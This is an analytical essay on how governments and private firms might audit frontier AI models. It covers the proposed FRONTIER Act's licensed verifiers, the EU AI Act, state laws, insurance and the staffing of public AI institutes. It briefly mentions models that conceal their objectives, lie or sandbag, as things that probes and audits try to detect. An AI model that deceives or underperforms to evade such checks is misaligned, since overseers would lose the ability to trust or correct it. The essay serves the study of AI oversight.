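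The licensed verifier would get "timely access upon request" to staff, systems, unredacted records and anything else reasonably necessary for its work. The bill doesn't mention activations or gradients, and it discusses weights mainly in terms of protecting them from theft. A developer could therefore argue that nobody needs to look inside a model to judge a safety framework. But the verifier must submit its methods for approval to get its licence, and if the government has approved a plan that includes probes, the developer would struggle to argue that the verifier doesn't need activations.

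Both kinds of examiner would work under security rules set by the developer. For annual audits, the rules can ban taking notes, copying files or removing anything from the building. An auditor could still read a safety committee's minutes under such rules, but one training probes would at least need to store thousands of scores on the developer's machines. The licensed verifier has more protection, because restrictions on it must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, and it must report any material limit on its access.

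A developer would also find it harder to influence the results than OpenAI and Anthropic do now. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer could redact trade secrets from the public version, but officials could read the original and review any redaction they considered too broad. The report would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

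Under the American bill, refusing access could cost a company up to $1 million a day for each violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of $30 billion would be $900 million. At the American bill's maximum rate, the penalty for a single violation would take almost two and a half years to reach that amount. A company that feared for its most valuable secret might decide to pay the American penalty for a while.

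Verifiers would need technically qualified staff and independence from the AI industry. They could subcontract parts of the work to specialists, so a general audit firm could hire an interpretability team for a month. Subcontractors would have to meet the same rules as the verifier on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

The judgement would be difficult even with complete access. The bill defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier would need to estimate the chance and size of a disaster and compare them with benefits such as medical discoveries. Interpretability could help a little in estimating the risk, by showing whether a model conceals its objectives, but it would not help estimate the benefits.

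The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan is revising the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of the use of AI to build new models. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, she will have to reintroduce it.

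Even after enactment, licensed verification would take time to start. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the department and developers used all their time, hiring a verifier would take about a year and a half, plus the time needed to approve an applicant.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Access to internals | Protection of secrets | Who examines |
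|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission can demand it in an investigation | Officials and experts have a duty of confidentiality | Commission staff or experts it appoints |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | "Appropriate" access | The developer weighs security risks | Internal teams and, with exceptions, qualified outsiders |
| California SB 53 | In force | None required | The developer can redact what it publishes | No outside audit required |
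| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; registration required from 2029 | None required | Verification organisations can redact their annual reports | Registered auditors; designation as a verifier is voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | None required | The developer can redact what it publishes | No outside audit required |
| Illinois | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | – | Independent auditors |
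| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Security rules on site; redacted public reports | Licensed verifiers and annual auditors |

### Should governments look inside?

The AI Act lets officials examine a model themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would leave this to private firms under government supervision. Researchers disagree about which is better.

Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies should do the examining, at least for the most sensitive work. They compared how nine industries in the United States and Europe divide auditing between government and private firms, and scored each on factors such as the severity of its risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Governments tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. In cybersecurity for nuclear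 plants, for instance, public bodies collect evidence alongside the operators' own teams and then judge it themselves.

Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box evaluations. They would leave black-box tests, and audits of a company's governance and security, largely to private firms. They argue that public inspectors can have security clearances and a legal mandate, and that a developer can't replace an inspector it finds too strict. American law also gives public inspectors a stronger reason to keep secrets. A federal employee who reveals a trade secret without authority can go to prison, whereas a private auditor who breaks a confidentiality agreement will more often face a lawsuit.

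Stein and colleagues also think a concentrated industry suits public inspectors. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. Five developers of equal size would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, above the 1,500 they give for nuclear energy. Private audit markets can expand quickly to serve many clients, but that ability matters less when there are only five developers to audit.

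This comparison can't show that public inspection works better. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how industries arrange their audits, not how effective those audits are. They assume that arrangements that fit an industry's conditions are usually good. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from only nine industries and no measure of success.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and speed to keep up with AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons. Pay is an obvious obstacle to governments hiring the experts they need. Stein and colleagues put the market salary of a nuclear cybersecurity analyst at $122,000, which a government can come close to matching. An experienced interpretability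 researcher at a frontier developer probably earns several times as much.

Stein and colleagues could reply that governments would need only a few such people, because private firms would do the rest. That would cost governments less, but they would still have to hire the experts they are least able to attract.

Governments also may not be neutral inspectors if they want AI for their armed forces or want their own companies to beat foreign ones. A government might prefer to keep a weakness secret and exploit it. British officials had a better reason for not telling Huawei about a flaw for a while, but the case shows that a government can use an audit finding for purposes other than getting the flaw fixed. A private auditor that published its results would make it harder for a government to keep such findings secret.

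### Should developers choose the examiner?

Supporters of the private model recognise that auditors have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for an agreeable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government and the power to withdraw accreditation. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

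Several of the proposers work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded, has received money from Fathom, which drafted model legislation for licensed verifiers, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks. These interests are a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but they are not a flaw in its argument.

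AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that developers should not select their own verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would then assess the risks, and an insurer that approved a dangerous model too easily would have to pay for the damage.

The FRONTIER Act strengthens this criticism because it would shield licensed verifiers from all lawsuits over a catastrophe except those for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would risk losing its licence, but not having to pay damages. The bill's sponsors can reply that few firms would accept work in which a single mistake could bankrupt them. They can add that the government could order a second assessment to check the first, and could revoke the licence of a verifier whose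 approved models turned out to be unsafe. These powers give verifiers a reason to be careful, but the licence matters most to a verifier that depends on the same few developers for its income.

Insurance also gives too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy covered $1 billion would have an expected loss of only $1 million a year, so it would have little financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, even though removing it would be worth a hundred times as much to society. Insurance works best for frequent, moderate harms, and the laws discussed here are mostly about rare disasters.

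Supporters of insurance could argue that a $1 million stake is better than none, and that the law could require larger policies. But insurers have almost no past AI disasters on which to base prices, and they would have to compete with everyone else for the few people who can examine a model. Their main contribution would be to pay those experts without depending on the developer's approval, provided that developers couldn't switch to whichever insurer asked the fewest questions.

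Connecticut will test a more modest version of private verification. According to AI Frontiers, the state's pilot programme can approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. If companies certified by one organisation later caused more harm than those certified by the others, the state would have some evidence that the organisation was too lenient. But a few years of ordinary incidents wouldn't reveal much about catastrophes.

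*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and considers third-party audits insufficient. The piece warns that if only a few firms qualify as verifiers, waiting for an appointment could become a hidden ban. A government office with too few experts would cause the same delays, and developers would have no other reviewer to turn to.

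Stein and colleagues discuss private auditors appointed by a public body, an arrangement the AI Act already permits. Most of this dispute overlooks it by treating "public" and "private" as the only choices. The auditors can be specialists on specialist salaries, and the developer doesn't choose them. The drawbacks are slow public tendering and the need for security clearances, which took six months at Huawei's centre. A government could address both by approving a pool of experts in advance. For interpretability, publicly appointed private auditors seem better than either civil servants alone or auditors chosen by the developer.

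### Do public institutes have the staff and access?

Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest evidence that a government can build technical skill. It helped run the sandbagging contest and wrote the tool that recorded activations in the GLM-5.1 enclave test. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But their work ranges from biological weapons to cyberattacks, and only some of them work on interpretability.

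The institute's access to closed models, which depends on agreements with developers, has been much less impressive than its staff. It was one of the two evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box work on a closed model by the institute or any other outsider. The institute has no legal powers, so it is in much the same position as METR or Apollo when a developer refuses access.

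The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, also relies on voluntary agreements. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the center's predecessor in 2024, while Britain had given its own institute's predecessor £100 million the year before. These starting budgets are a poor guide to what either institute can do now. As a rough first approximation, Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing.

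The EU's AI Office has the legal power that both institutes lack. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they handle many other duties under the AI Act, and the office pays METR to do some of its technical work. This gives the office outside expertise without letting a developer choose the expert. But METR is a small organisation, and six of its employees work inside Anthropic while it advises the regulator, so the AI Office has to know which METR staff are doing which job.

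Governments would still need experts under a private system. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would have to decide whether each applicant's methods were good enough, and withdraw a licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Suppose an applicant proposed to detect deception with a probe that had worked well on simple lies. An official who didn't know how often such probes miss other kinds of lies might approve it, and a developer could then cite a government-licensed verifier as evidence that its model was honest.
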